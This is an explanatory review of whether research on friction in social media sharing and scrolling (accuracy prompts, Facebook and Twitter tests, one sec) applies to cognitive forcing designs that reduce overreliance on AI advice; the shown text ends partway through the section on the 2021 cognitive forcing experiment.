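# Social media friction and AI-assisted decisions: what carries over

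## The argument from social media to AI decisions

In software design, friction is a feature deliberately added to make a person spend more time, effort or thought before completing an action, such as a pause, an extra click or a question. Social media researchers have studied it as a way to slow the spread of false news and curb compulsive scrolling. Researchers who study how people use advice from artificial intelligence (AI) work with a similar idea called cognitive forcing, and several writers treat the two as the same. If they are right, the social media research could guide the design of AI assistants. That depends on how similar using social media is to taking advice from AI.

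One decision is whether to share a post. Someone scrolling through a feed sees a political headline from an unfamiliar site, with a count of likes and the names of two friends who have shared it. Sharing it takes one tap. In some cases, Facebook has added a step after that tap that asks the user to confirm the share, as Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) describe in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*.

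The other is accepting an AI's answer. A person taking a quiz has to find the smallest number of tables that will seat 190 wedding guests, eight to a table, and can press a button to see which answer an AI model would choose. Suppose the model chooses 23. Anyone who does the multiplication will notice that 23 tables seat only 184 people, but accepting the answer takes one click. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this question in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, and required some participants to click a second button before they could see the model's answer.

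### What counts as friction

Sharing friction adds a step before a user can share a post. *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2023) gives examples such as prompts to reflect, small payments and short quizzes. Scrolling friction comes before or during the use of a feed or app, usually to reduce use. The designs collected in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) include a breathing animation that plays before an app opens and a feed that withholds the next post until the user reacts to the current one.

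An accuracy prompt is a short reminder or question that makes people consider whether content is true before they share it. Researchers judge these prompts by sharing discernment, the difference between how often people share true content and how often they share false content. A user who shares 30 of every 100 true headlines and 20 of every 100 false ones has a discernment of ten percentage points. If an obstacle lowers both rates by ten points, discernment stays the same, although fewer false headlines are shared. Papers differ on whether to distinguish accuracy prompts from friction. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) gives "accuracy nudges" and "friction" as two names for prompts that appear before posting, while the *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation* lists accuracy prompts and friction separately among nine types of intervention.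 A prompt that asks for a rating clearly adds a step to sharing, while a simple reminder adds at most a moment of thought.

Cognitive forcing adds a step at the moment of decision to make a person reason before accepting an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took the idea from medicine, where the step can be a checklist, a "diagnostic time-out" or a request to rule out an alternative. With AI advice, it often means a commit-first design, in which the person records a judgment before seeing the AI's answer and may then revise it, or a delay design, in which the answer appears only after a wait.

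These designs are meant to change reliance, which researchers distinguish from trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with the advice, and a person may follow a system without trusting it much. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both. A high score doesn't prove that reliance is appropriate. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will overrely whenever the model is wrong. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the person relied on the AI, since the two may have agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) explains that some researchers therefore record a person's answer both before and after the advice.

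Set side by side, the outcomes in the two fields look alike:

| | Sharing a post | Accepting an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| The person lets an error through | Shares a false headline | Overreliance |
| The person stops something sound | Holds back a true headline | Underreliance |
| The measure that covers both | Sharing discernment | Appropriate reliance |

Friction makes an action take more effort but, unlike a block, doesn't prevent it. Collins and colleagues contrast free access to a model's answer, no access, and access that takes more effort, and only the last is friction. On social media, blocks include removing a post and banning the account that posted it. A quiz that users must pass before they can share is friction, because they can still share once they pass.

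A warning that requires no action is not friction either. Users can ignore the line under ChatGPT's input box that says the chatbot can make mistakes. By contrast, around the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter covered some misleading posts with a warning that was friction because users had to click through it. Many writers define friction more loosely. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) groups disclaimers and extra clicks together as "friction mechanisms", and *A Special Interest Group on Designed and Engineered Friction in Interaction* (Gould, Chuang and colleagues, 2021) counts content warnings on posts as friction. This looser definition is a problem because the effect of a warning that people can ignore is poor evidence about the effect of a step that they must complete.

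Gould and colleagues also observe that friction has no settled definition, and that nobody has decided whether an obstacle must work to qualify. Defining friction by what the designer adds is safer. An extra click that everyone makes without thinking is then still friction, and researchers can count it as a failure.

### Fast and deliberate thinking

Researchers in both fields explain friction with dual-process theory, which many readers know from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The theory divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast and automatic, and relies on habit and rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it sparingly because it takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues point out that System 1 includes the pattern-matching of experienced professionals, so it isn't a defect. But it also leads to predictable errors, and designers add friction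 in the hope that people will switch to System 2 before they make one. In the research on social media and distraction, *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) applies the theory to tools against distraction, and gives the habit of picking up a phone to check for notifications as an example of System 1. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses it to classify what people do on X, formerly Twitter. A like, which takes one click and no reading, counts as fast, and a written reply counts as slow. Buçinca and colleagues use the same theory to explain why people accept an AI's suggestion without examining it.

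### The five premises

The inference from social media to AI decisions runs as follows:

1. Small obstacles before sharing or scrolling improve what people do.
2. They work by making people use judgment they already have.
3. People accept AI answers in the same unthinking way.
4. An obstacle before acceptance will therefore make them reject more wrong answers without rejecting many right ones.
5. Users will put up with it.

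In premise 1, "improve" means better discernment when applied to sharing, but when applied to scrolling it usually means less use, or use that the person intended. A breathing exercise succeeds if it leads people to close an app, whereas an obstacle that drove people away from a reliable AI model would do harm. Evidence on sharing is therefore more directly relevant to AI advice than evidence on scrolling.

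For premise 2 there is an explicit model. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, trace a meaningful part of the sharing of false news to inattention. People can often tell true headlines from false ones and would rather not share the false ones, they argue, but a feed draws attention to other things, such as likes, friends and political loyalty. They express this as a utility model, a formula for how much a person expects to gain from a choice. In slightly simplified notation, the utility of sharing a post *x* is

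U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

F(x) stands for whether the post is false or misleading, and C₂ to Cₖ stand for its other qualities, such as how funny it is or how well it fits the person's politics. Each β measures how much the person cares about that quality. Each a is 1 if the person is attending to that quality at that moment and 0 if not. Attention is limited, so only some of the a's can be 1 at once. When a₁ is 0, the first term vanishes, and even a person who hates spreading falsehoods (a large β₁) will share a false post as readily as a true one with the same other qualities. An accuracy prompt makes it more likely that a₁ is 1. It doesn't change the βs or give the person any information about the headline, so it relies on judgment the person already has.

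Other explanations are possible. Some people knowingly share falsehoods to provoke, and Pennycook and Rand accept that a reminder would do little to stop them. Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, asked people to explain how they knew whether a headline was true, and suggests several ways this form of friction might help. Explaining may lead people to consult what they know. The pause may let them resist a gut reaction. Or the request may encourage a norm of accuracy, so that people come to value truth over entertainment when they share. This last effect would change the βs. If it accounts for most of the benefit, premise 2 fails and the case for friction in AI-assisted decisions weakens, because someone who asks an AI a question normally wants a correct answer already.

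Premise 3 rests on a proposal by Buçinca and colleagues. They suggest that people seldom weigh each AI suggestion on its merits, because doing so takes effort. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is and follow or ignore its suggestions accordingly. Even an explanation attached to the answer may then serve only as a sign of competence. This is fast thinking, but it differs from the inattention in Pennycook and Rand's model, where people deciding whether to share a post aren't thinking about whether it is true. Someone using an AI may want a true answer and rely on the AI's general competence to get it. Dual-process theory puts both kinds of thinking under System 1, but that alone does not show that the same obstacle will interrupt both.

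For premise 4 to hold, people must switch to slower thinking and then be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one, as with the wedding tables. Where they lack the knowledge to do so, an obstacle might make them more sceptical of every answer, replacing overreliance with underreliance. It might also change only how long they take.

Premise 5 concerns both patience and habit. Gould and colleagues ask how designers can give people room to think without frustrating them too much, and how quickly people get used to an obstacle and start clicking through it. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to least like the designs that made them think hardest. Tolerance may also vary with Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

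### Who has drawn the comparison

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from research on interfaces in general. In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) used the word "microboundary" for a small obstacle before an interaction that gives people a moment to reflect and prompts a switch from System 1 to System 2. They compared it to keeping a credit card in a block of ice, which the owner must let melt before spending. Their cases included office workers who kept work email in a separate app so they wouldn't drift into it at weekends. In 2021, Gould, Cox and others proposed a discussion group on friction, with examples from Facebook, Twitter and computer security dialogs. The medical research that led to cognitive forcing is older. P. Croskerry published an article on the use of cognitive forcing in clinical decisions in 2003.

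Lawyers connected social media and AI decisions early. In 2023, Frischmann and Benesch's *Friction-in-Design Regulation* called for rules that would build friction into both digital networks and "supposedly smart" algorithmic systems. *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, an interview with Brett Frischmann, mentions doom-scrolling in its first sentence and AI systems in its second.

Collins and colleagues went further in 2024 and treated the terms as equivalent. They define friction as a design element that makes an AI's output slower or harder to reach "by prompting conscious consideration of the task at hand", and they add that other researchers call it a nudge, a microboundary or cognitive forcing. But many nudges remove effort, as when an employer enrols staff in a savings plan automatically. The definition also makes something like premise 2 part of the meaning of friction, so an obstacle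 that only annoyed people into giving up would not count. It also concerns access to an answer the person has not yet seen, whereas sharing friction applies when the person can already see the headline.

Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, offer a behavioural model rather than a definition. They classify helpful friction by whether it holds back or stimulates an action, and by whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens up new possibilities. They call friction that holds back an action to serve an existing goal "Saving me from myself", and put both X's "Read before you post" feature and ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes in this category. Only X's feature interrupts the user, and Chen and Schmidt themselves call ChatGPT's notice an insufficient degree of friction.

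By 2026 the link had become routine in research on AI interfaces. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *The case against efficiency*, still discuss friction as a social media issue, but *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an October paper on generative AI, presents cognitive forcing and waiting time as forms of friction without further argument. In the most systematic work, Chen and Gero gathered 73 designs from 24 papers on digital wellbeing, social media, decision support, AI-assisted writing and programming education. They sorted most of them into designs that ask the user to contribute something, designs that restrict access and designs that reshape what the system shows. They put an accuracy prompt for news headlines in the same group as Buçinca and colleagues' commit-first design, and a quiz before sharing a post in the same group as Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second delay.

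This sorting groups designs by what the user has to do, so two designs in the same group may still affect thinking differently. Chen and Gero, who later built six chatbot designs from the collection, also noticed that many wellbeing and social media designs aim to make people stop, whereas they wanted people to keep using the chatbot and think more while using it. They tried a long delay before each reply, modelled on an app that helps people stay off their phones, but dropped it because it risked feeling like a punishment in a conversation of short turns.

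## What friction does to sharing and scrolling

An obstacle in front of the share button can make people share less, and it can also raise the proportion of shared posts that are true. Premise 1, that small obstacles improve what people do, depends on the second effect, because an obstacle that stopped true and false posts at the same rate would only reduce the amount of sharing.

The user in the earlier example shares 30 of 100 true posts and 20 of 100 false ones. If an obstacle makes the user abandon one in five shares, true and false alike, 24 true and 16 false posts are still shared. False shares fall by a fifth, but 40% of the user's shares are still false, and sharing discernment drops from ten percentage points to eight. If the obstacle instead stops ten of the false shares and none of the true ones, only 25% of the shared posts are false and discernment doubles to 20 points.

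In a survey, researchers can measure discernment directly because they choose the headlines and know which are true. On a real platform, nobody has checked most posts, so researchers often compare how much sharing falls for reliable sources and for unreliable ones.

### Explaining a headline

The clearest case of a better mix comes from an experiment by Fazio, who recruited 501 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw 24 political headlines laid out like Facebook posts, half of them true. For each headline, 241 participants had to explain how they knew it was true or false before rating, from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to share it. The other 260 only gave the rating.

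The control group, who didn't have to explain themselves, gave true and false headlines similar average ratings (2.17 and 2.11). People who had to explain themselves rated true headlines about the same as the control group did (2.20), but rated false ones lower (1.79). In the control group, 57% would probably share at least one false headline, compared with 39% in the group that explained.

The effect was weaker for headlines that people had already seen. At the start of the experiment, participants had said how interesting they found half of the headlines. Explaining lowered the rating of new false headlines from 2.16 to 1.74, but lowered the rating of repeated ones only from 2.07 to 1.85. Fazio suggests that repetition makes a claim feel truer, so explaining does less to undermine it. When a story keeps reappearing on a platform, friction may therefore help most the first time a user sees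 it.

These ratings were for hypothetical shares and started low, so they had little room to fall. Fazio cites earlier research in which the headlines that survey participants were most willing to share also spread more on Twitter.

### Rating a single headline

Accuracy prompts require much less of people. In the version that researchers have tested most, participants rate the accuracy of one neutral headline at the start of a survey and then decide what to share without further interruption. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein, Mosleh and colleagues, 2021) reports survey experiments of this kind and a field experiment on Twitter. In the field experiment, the researchers sent messages about accuracy to more than 5,000 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two far-right sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. The users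 then shared better-quality news.

The best estimate of the size of the effect in surveys comes from Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*. They pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. They had never published 11 of these experiments, so the pooled result doesn't depend on which studies looked good enough to print. They converted the willingness to share into a scale from 0 to 1:

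| | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

In Pennycook and Rand's pooled estimate, prompts raised discernment, the gap between willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72%. The percentage is large because the gap started out so small; the gain is only about 0.04 of the scale. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10%, and willingness to share true ones didn't change significantly. In Fazio's experiment, having participants explain each headline cut the sharing of false ones by about 0.06 of the scale, nearly twice the reduction from prompts. The comparison is rough, since all of Fazio's participants came from Mechanical Turk, where Pennycook and Rand found larger effects than in more representative samples.

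In the pooled data, experiments that combined the headline rating with further prompts had about twice the effect of the rating alone. The effect was somewhat larger over the first four headlines, then held steady to the end of the session. But each session had only 20 to 30 headlines, so the experiments didn't test whether the effect lasts through weeks of prompts. In the eight experiments that checked whether participants were paying attention, the prompts had no detectable effect on the roughly one third who failed most of the checks.

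### Replications

Other groups have had more trouble finding the effect. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues reported that rating one headline nearly tripled people's discernment about COVID-19 news. Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden repeated that test in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions* (2021). They found no effect with 701 participants, then recruited another 882 and found a small effect in the combined data. The difference between true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it. The p-value of .017 was not adjusted for testing the data twice, which raises the chance of a false positive. FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists this attempt and another in Kyrgyzstan, India and the United States, and classes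 both as mixed.

Some researchers suspected that accuracy prompts did nothing for American conservatives. Martel, Rathje and colleagues settled much of this disagreement in 2024 with an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree plan the analysis together. They pooled 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways. In every analysis, accuracy prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives. But when the prompt was to rate a single headline, it worked less well for them than for Democrats.

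Five later studies with 7,286 people seem at first to contradict these findings (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024, *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*). Inoculation means teaching people to recognise a manipulation technique, here with a video about emotional manipulation. The video alone helped people spot emotional manipulation but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. People got better at telling them apart when the video was paired with an accuracy prompt, because they believed more of the true headlines.

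The studies measured what people believed, whereas the earlier experiments measured what they would share. The utility model behind premise 2 can explain why a prompt alone would help with sharing but not with belief. A person who has to say whether a headline is true is already paying full attention to accuracy (a₁ is already 1), so a reminder can't increase that attention. Someone judging an AI's answer may well be in the same position.

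### A message that also cut true sharing

An intervention can easily reduce the sharing of false content by making people wary of everything. In *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024) tested a blunt message telling people that others were spreading lies on social media, that they themselves had the power to make a difference, and that they should call out fake news when they saw it. The message required no action, so it wasn't strictly friction, but it shows what can happen when an intervention makes people more suspicious without helping them judge what to be suspicious of.

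In three experiments with a total of about 10,000 people, the message made participants less willing to share false posts, by 0.25, 0.16 and 0.20 points on a six-point scale. In the two experiments that also tracked true posts, it made them less willing to share one that fact-checkers had rated true, by 0.20 and 0.16 points. In the last experiment, it also reduced the sharing of harmless viral posts, such as a Peanuts cartoon, by 0.11 points. Porter and colleagues treat the lower willingness to share false posts as better discernment, but discernment measured as the gap between true and false sharing hardly changed. The evidence on true news is limited because only one of the 16 posts was a true news story that fact-checkers had examined.

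The last experiment, with 4,900 participants, also included an accuracy prompt. The prompt had no significant effect on the sharing of false or true posts, even though the sample was large enough to detect a very small effect. Porter and colleagues don't conclude that such prompts never work, because published evidence supports them. Another group read an unrelated, nonpolitical article instead of the message and also became less willing to share the harmless posts. Some of the fall in sharing may therefore come from showing people anything at all first.

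### What happened on Facebook and Twitter

The platforms have tested friction on far more people, but their reports are selective. In the most detailed one, Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues at Facebook describe a randomised test of a pop-up that appeared when users tried to share a link mentioning COVID-19. It gave basic facts about the website behind the link, pointed to Facebook's COVID-19 information page, and offered two buttons, "Continue" and "Go back".

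Users cancelled 45.82% of the shares that triggered the pop-up. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.51% of cases, and in about 41% they clicked outside the pop-up, which closed it and cancelled the share. Some of those who clicked outside had presumably decided against sharing, while others may just have wanted to close the pop-up.

Users also got used to the pop-up. Among those who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first viewing and the tenth. The rate levelled off around the fifth viewing, well above zero. Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues take this as evidence that the pop-up remains useful after the novelty has worn off.

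The test also provides some evidence of a better mix of content. Views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misinformation fell by 5.25%, while views of links in general fell by only 0.44%. Among health links, views of misinformation fell by 12.90% and views overall by 1.53%. Users may have held back false links and shared sound ones, but the pop-up appeared only on links about COVID-19, a topic on which misinformation may have been unusually common. If it was, misinformation would fall faster than other content even if users cancelled their shares at random. The pop-up also gave facts about the website, so its effect can't be attributed to the pause alone.

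One of two kinds of friction Twitter tried in 2020 was a prompt that appeared when users were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened. It reminded them that headlines don't tell the full story. According to company figures in TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* (2020), people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number who opened an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Twitter also said that some people decided not to retweet after reading. These figures don't measure whether the articles people went on to share were any more accurate.

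The other change came on 20 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election. When users pressed the retweet button, Twitter invited them to add a comment and post a "quote tweet" instead. In an update on its election measures, Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%. Combined, they fell by 20%, which implies that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of the total. Twitter argued that the change had slowed misleading information by reducing sharing overall. This is the failure case in premise 1, where the platform becomes quieter.

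Twitter had also hoped that people would add thoughts of their own, but 45% of the extra comments were a single word and 70% had fewer than 25 characters. In December the company restored the ordinary retweet button.

In *Sharing News Left and Right*, the economists Ershov and Morales (2024) compared how often users retweeted US news outlets before and after the change, using over 160,000 of the outlets' tweets. Retweets fell by more than 15% on average. The fall was no larger, and if anything smaller, for outlets that independent raters considered less factual. So the friction reduced the amount of news people shared without shifting sharing toward more factual outlets.

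It did change the political balance. Retweets of left-wing outlets fell by about 20%, and those of right-wing outlets by only 5%. Ershov and Morales tested other explanations, including bots and differences in the tone of the tweets, and concluded that conservative users had responded less to the same prompt. They found a similar pattern with college football, where the change had less effect on teams from mostly Republican counties. Traffic from Twitter to the outlets' own websites also fell, again more for left-wing outlets.

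This is the strongest field evidence against premise 1 as a general rule. Twitter asked users to add a comment, whereas Fazio asked participants whether a post was true. Twitter users could write one word or retweet without commenting.

### A simulation with and without learning

*A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that helps explain why an obstacle might reduce sharing without improving the quality of what people share. The simulated users follow one another, and each has a short feed of posts from the accounts they follow. Every post has a quality score, which stands for something like accuracy, and an engagement score, which stands for how appealing it looks. The program draws the two scores independently, so an appealing post is no more likely to be accurate than a dull one.

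The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Some of the users become active.
2. Each active user has a 50% chance of writing a new post. Otherwise, the user tries to share one from the feed.
3. With probability *f*, friction stops the share, because the user thinks better of it or fails a quiz.
4. If nothing stops the share, the user picks a post from the feed. The more engaging a post is, the likelier the user is to pick it.
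5. Users who have met friction before may have learned from it. With probability *ℓ*, such a user picks by quality instead of engagement.
6. The chosen post goes to the top of the followers' feeds and pushes out the oldest one if the feed is full.

If *eᵢ* is the engagement of post *i* and *qᵢ* its quality, the chance that a user picks it is

P(i) = eᵢ / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) before learning, and

P(i) = qᵢ / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) after learning.

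In a hypothetical feed with only two posts, a false rumour (engagement 0.9, quality 0.2) and a careful report (engagement 0.3, quality 0.8), a user who hasn't learned will pick the rumour 75% of the time. If friction stops one share in ten, the rumour is shared 67.5% of the time and the report 22.5%, so the rumour is still three times as likely to spread as the report. A user who has learned will pick the rumour only 20% of the time.

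The full simulation behaves the same way. Without learning, friction reduced the number of posts but didn't raise their average quality at any strength. Setting *f* to 0.1 stops only 5% of all actions, because half of them are new posts. At that setting, average quality rose to about 0.41 when users learned half the time and to about 0.47, an increase of more than a third, when they always learned.

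More friction didn't help further, because it also stopped the users who had learned to choose well. Jahn and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a post's popularity and its quality, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when their rankings match perfectly. Without learning, the correlation was about 0. At best it reached 0.139, so popularity was still a poor guide to quality.

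The result for friction alone follows from the simulation's assumption that friction is equally likely to stop good and bad posts, so it can't change the mix. The simulation therefore can't show that a pause fails with real people, who may use it to think about the post, as Fazio's participants seem to have done. It also assumes that users who have learned can see how good a post is. It does show that an obstacle must change how people choose in order to do more than reduce volume, and Twitter's retweet prompt apparently didn't change how people chose.

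Jahn and colleagues propose that real platforms sometimes require users to pass a short quiz on the platform's misinformation rules before sharing. In November 2025, the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* described a field experiment as the next step. It would run on a major platform if one agreed to cooperate, and otherwise on a simulated one.

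### Inattention and its rivals

Whether an obstacle changes how people choose depends on why they share false posts. According to the inattention account behind premise 2, people could often recognise a false post but aren't thinking about accuracy when they share it. Other possible explanations include that they believe the post, that they know it is false but want to entertain or show which side they are on, or that they share out of habit.

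Pennycook and colleagues tried to measure how much each of the first three causes contributes. They asked some participants to rate the accuracy of every headline immediately before deciding whether to share it, and compared them with people who only decided whether to share. The ratings cut the sharing of false headlines by 51%, which the researchers, who are the main proponents of the inattention theory, attributed to inattention. Another 33% of the original sharing consisted of headlines that people wrongly believed, and the remaining 16% consisted of headlines that they had just rated as inaccurate but shared anyway.

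The pooled experiments also support the account. If prompts make people use their own judgment, they should reduce the sharing of headlines that look false more than of headlines that look true. Pennycook and Rand tested this with 357 headlines whose plausibility other people had rated. Within experiments, the correlation between how accurate a headline seemed and how the prompt changed its sharing was 0.77, very strong for research of this kind. Prompts also helped most with the sets of headlines where people had been least discerning about what they shared. Pennycook and Rand argue that confusion about what is true would have produced the opposite pattern, since a reminder can't help people who don't know the answer.

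The same correlation shows the limit of what a prompt can do. People act on how true a headline seems to them, and their impressions can be wrong. In earlier tests of the headlines used in some of these studies, people judged only about 60% of the true ones to be accurate. Pennycook and Rand accept that if most of a group believes a false claim, a prompt won't improve what that group shares.

Political loyalty also affects sharing. In the pooled data, people were clearly more willing to share headlines that suited their party, but they were no worse at favouring true headlines over false ones within that group. Accuracy prompts also improved discernment more for these headlines than for uncongenial ones. This does not quite fit a simple signalling account. If people had mainly been sharing claims they knew to be false in order to support their side, a reminder about accuracy should have made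 little difference.

Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence for the rivals in *Self-certification*. They set up a simulated social network and told participants to gain as many followers as they could by sharing posts. In their first experiment, 149 people saw 20 news posts about the war in Ukraine, half of them false. One group decided whether to share each post. A second group had to say whether the post was true before deciding. A third group did the same but could share only the posts they had called true, which Howe and colleagues call self-certification.

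Merely answering the question didn't significantly improve discernment. The 5-percentage-point rise could easily be chance in such a small sample. Self-certification raised discernment by 17 points. The two groups that judged the posts were about equally good at telling true from false, so the difference came from how they used that judgment when sharing. People in the second group shared more posts than they had called true, so they knowingly shared some they had called false. People in the third group would have had to lie to do that, and most didn't.

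The set-up encouraged this behaviour because a false post gained as many followers as a true one, though real platforms reward false posts too. In a second experiment, Howe and colleagues tested whether stronger feelings would lead people to lie. They recruited 200 Republicans and 200 Democrats and chose political posts that people had said they wanted to share. They asked whether a post was true only after participants had said whether they would share it, as a platform would. Across the paper's three experiments, they report that self-certification markedly reduced the sharing of false posts. Self-certification is partly friction and partly a block, since users cannot share a post they call false.

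In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue that habit explains why people share inaccurate posts. Likes and comments reward people for sharing interesting posts, whether or not they are accurate, and with enough repetition the sharing becomes automatic. Ceylan and Wood propose adding a "Trust" button beside the usual ones, so that users can reward each other for reliable posts without making sharing harder. In their experiments, people gave more Trusts to accurate posts than to inaccurate ones. People who received Trusts then shared accurate posts more often, even when they were less interesting, and shared interesting but inaccurate posts less often.

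An interruption may weaken a habit for a while, but the habit is likely to return if the rewards stay the same. That would fit the early fall in cancellations on Facebook, although the same pattern would appear if users had just learned to ignore the pop-up.

Premise 2 is partly right. Prompts seem to work by getting people to use judgment they already have, and they work best when people can recognise a false post but haven't stopped to consider it. They do little for someone who believes the post or doesn't care whether it is true. An obstacle can still change what such a person shares, as self-certification did, but it does so by changing what sharing requires rather than what the person notices.

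### Scrolling

Researchers studying scrolling measure how much people use an app, whether they use it as they intended, and how they feel about the obstacle, because scrolling usually doesn't involve choosing between a true and a false option. In their review of earlier designs, Chen and Gero report that such interventions have reduced distraction and mindless scrolling, given people a stronger sense of control, and improved their memory of what they saw. They also note recurring annoyance and frustration.

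Lyngs and colleagues (2020), in *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted*, studied 58 university students who wanted more control over their Facebook use. They logged the students' use for six weeks and changed the site during the middle two. Some students received reminders of what they had come to Facebook to do, which is a form of friction. Others had their news feed removed, which is a block rather than friction. A control group saw only a different background colour. Both the reminders and the removal of the feed helped students stay on task, but many found the reminders annoying, and some of those without a feed worried about missing information.

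The largest body of data comes from one sec, an app that people install on their phones to interrupt other apps. When the user taps, say, Instagram, one sec makes them wait through a breathing exercise and then asks whether they still want to open it. *Directing Smartphone Use through the Self-Nudge App One Sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. In 36% of cases, users closed the app after the interruption. By the sixth week, they were also trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first. On Facebook, by contrast, the pop-up lost some of its effect over the first few exposures and then held steady.

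In a further experiment with 500 people, the same researchers tested the parts of the design separately. Offering people a way to back out had the largest effect, and the delay also helped. A message inviting them to think about what they were doing had no detectable effect. This fits poorly with premise 2, which attributes the benefit of friction to deliberation. People who have already decided to use their phones less may need only an easy way to back out.

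Haliburton and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, tracked 1,039 users of one sec for an average of 13 weeks. Most had set the obstacle to appear before social media apps. Over time, they tried to open those apps less often and more intentionally. Many users took breaks from the interruptions, and their use quickly improved again when they came back. Both studies followed people who had installed the app to cut down, and they are likely to tolerate an obstacle better than users on whom a platform imposes one.

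*Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024) compared an ordinary endless feed with one in which users had to react to each post before they could see the next. In this small study of 30 participants, those who had to react were significantly better at recognising the posts afterwards, but most participants found the interface frustrating.

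## The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

If premise 4 is right, an obstacle before an AI's answer will make people reject more wrong answers without rejecting many right ones. Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people, a set of meal photographs and a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. They based their obstacles on steps doctors had tried against misdiagnosis.

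### Cognitive forcing in medicine

In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the medical researcher Pat Croskerry argued that faulty thinking underlies most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of these errors. Croskerry's proposed remedy was metacognition, or watching one's own thinking. A doctor who knows where reasoning tends to go wrong can adopt a rule that interrupts it at that point. Croskerry described universal, generic and specific versions of these rules, and thought practising doctors and trainees could learn them.

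Such a rule works only if the doctor remembers to apply it. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) defined cognitive forcing functions as rules that depend on a clinician consciously stepping back and considering alternatives. The paper places these rules in a larger family of "forcing functions" that vary in strictness. Removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards is a block, because it makes one kind of mistake impossible. Explicit if-then rules and gentle nudges are milder and closer to friction.

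Some of the habits that Croskerry and colleagues list look much like designs that researchers later built into AI interfaces. Surgical teams can take a planned time-out in the operating room, which resembles a delay design. Some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and clinicians can ask colleagues to hold back a diagnosis until they have formed their own impression. This resembles a commit-first design, though Croskerry and colleagues knew of no published examples of it.

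The medical evidence is mixed. In *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016) reviewed ways to improve doctors' diagnoses and found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports less consistent results. In a randomised trial, mental health professionals who had learned about thinking errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes on written cases. A mnemonic checklist also improved medical students' diagnoses. But in another study, training in cognitive forcing strategies didn't reduce students' errors on computer-based cases.

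Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Doctors must remember a warning from training later, while a checklist or a diagnostic time-out interrupts them as they decide. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than education did. They also point out that doctors often misdiagnose patients because they are biased or combine information badly, rather than because they lack knowledge. Premise 2 is a similar claim about people who share false headlines.

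### Why explanations weren't enough

By 2021, researchers had noticed that people making decisions with an accurate AI usually did better than people deciding alone, but worse than the AI would have done by itself, partly because they accepted its mistakes. Many researchers had hoped that if the AI explained its reasons, people would notice when those reasons were bad. In several experiments, explanations didn't help people catch the mistakes. In some, the mere presence of an explanation made people more willing to follow the AI.

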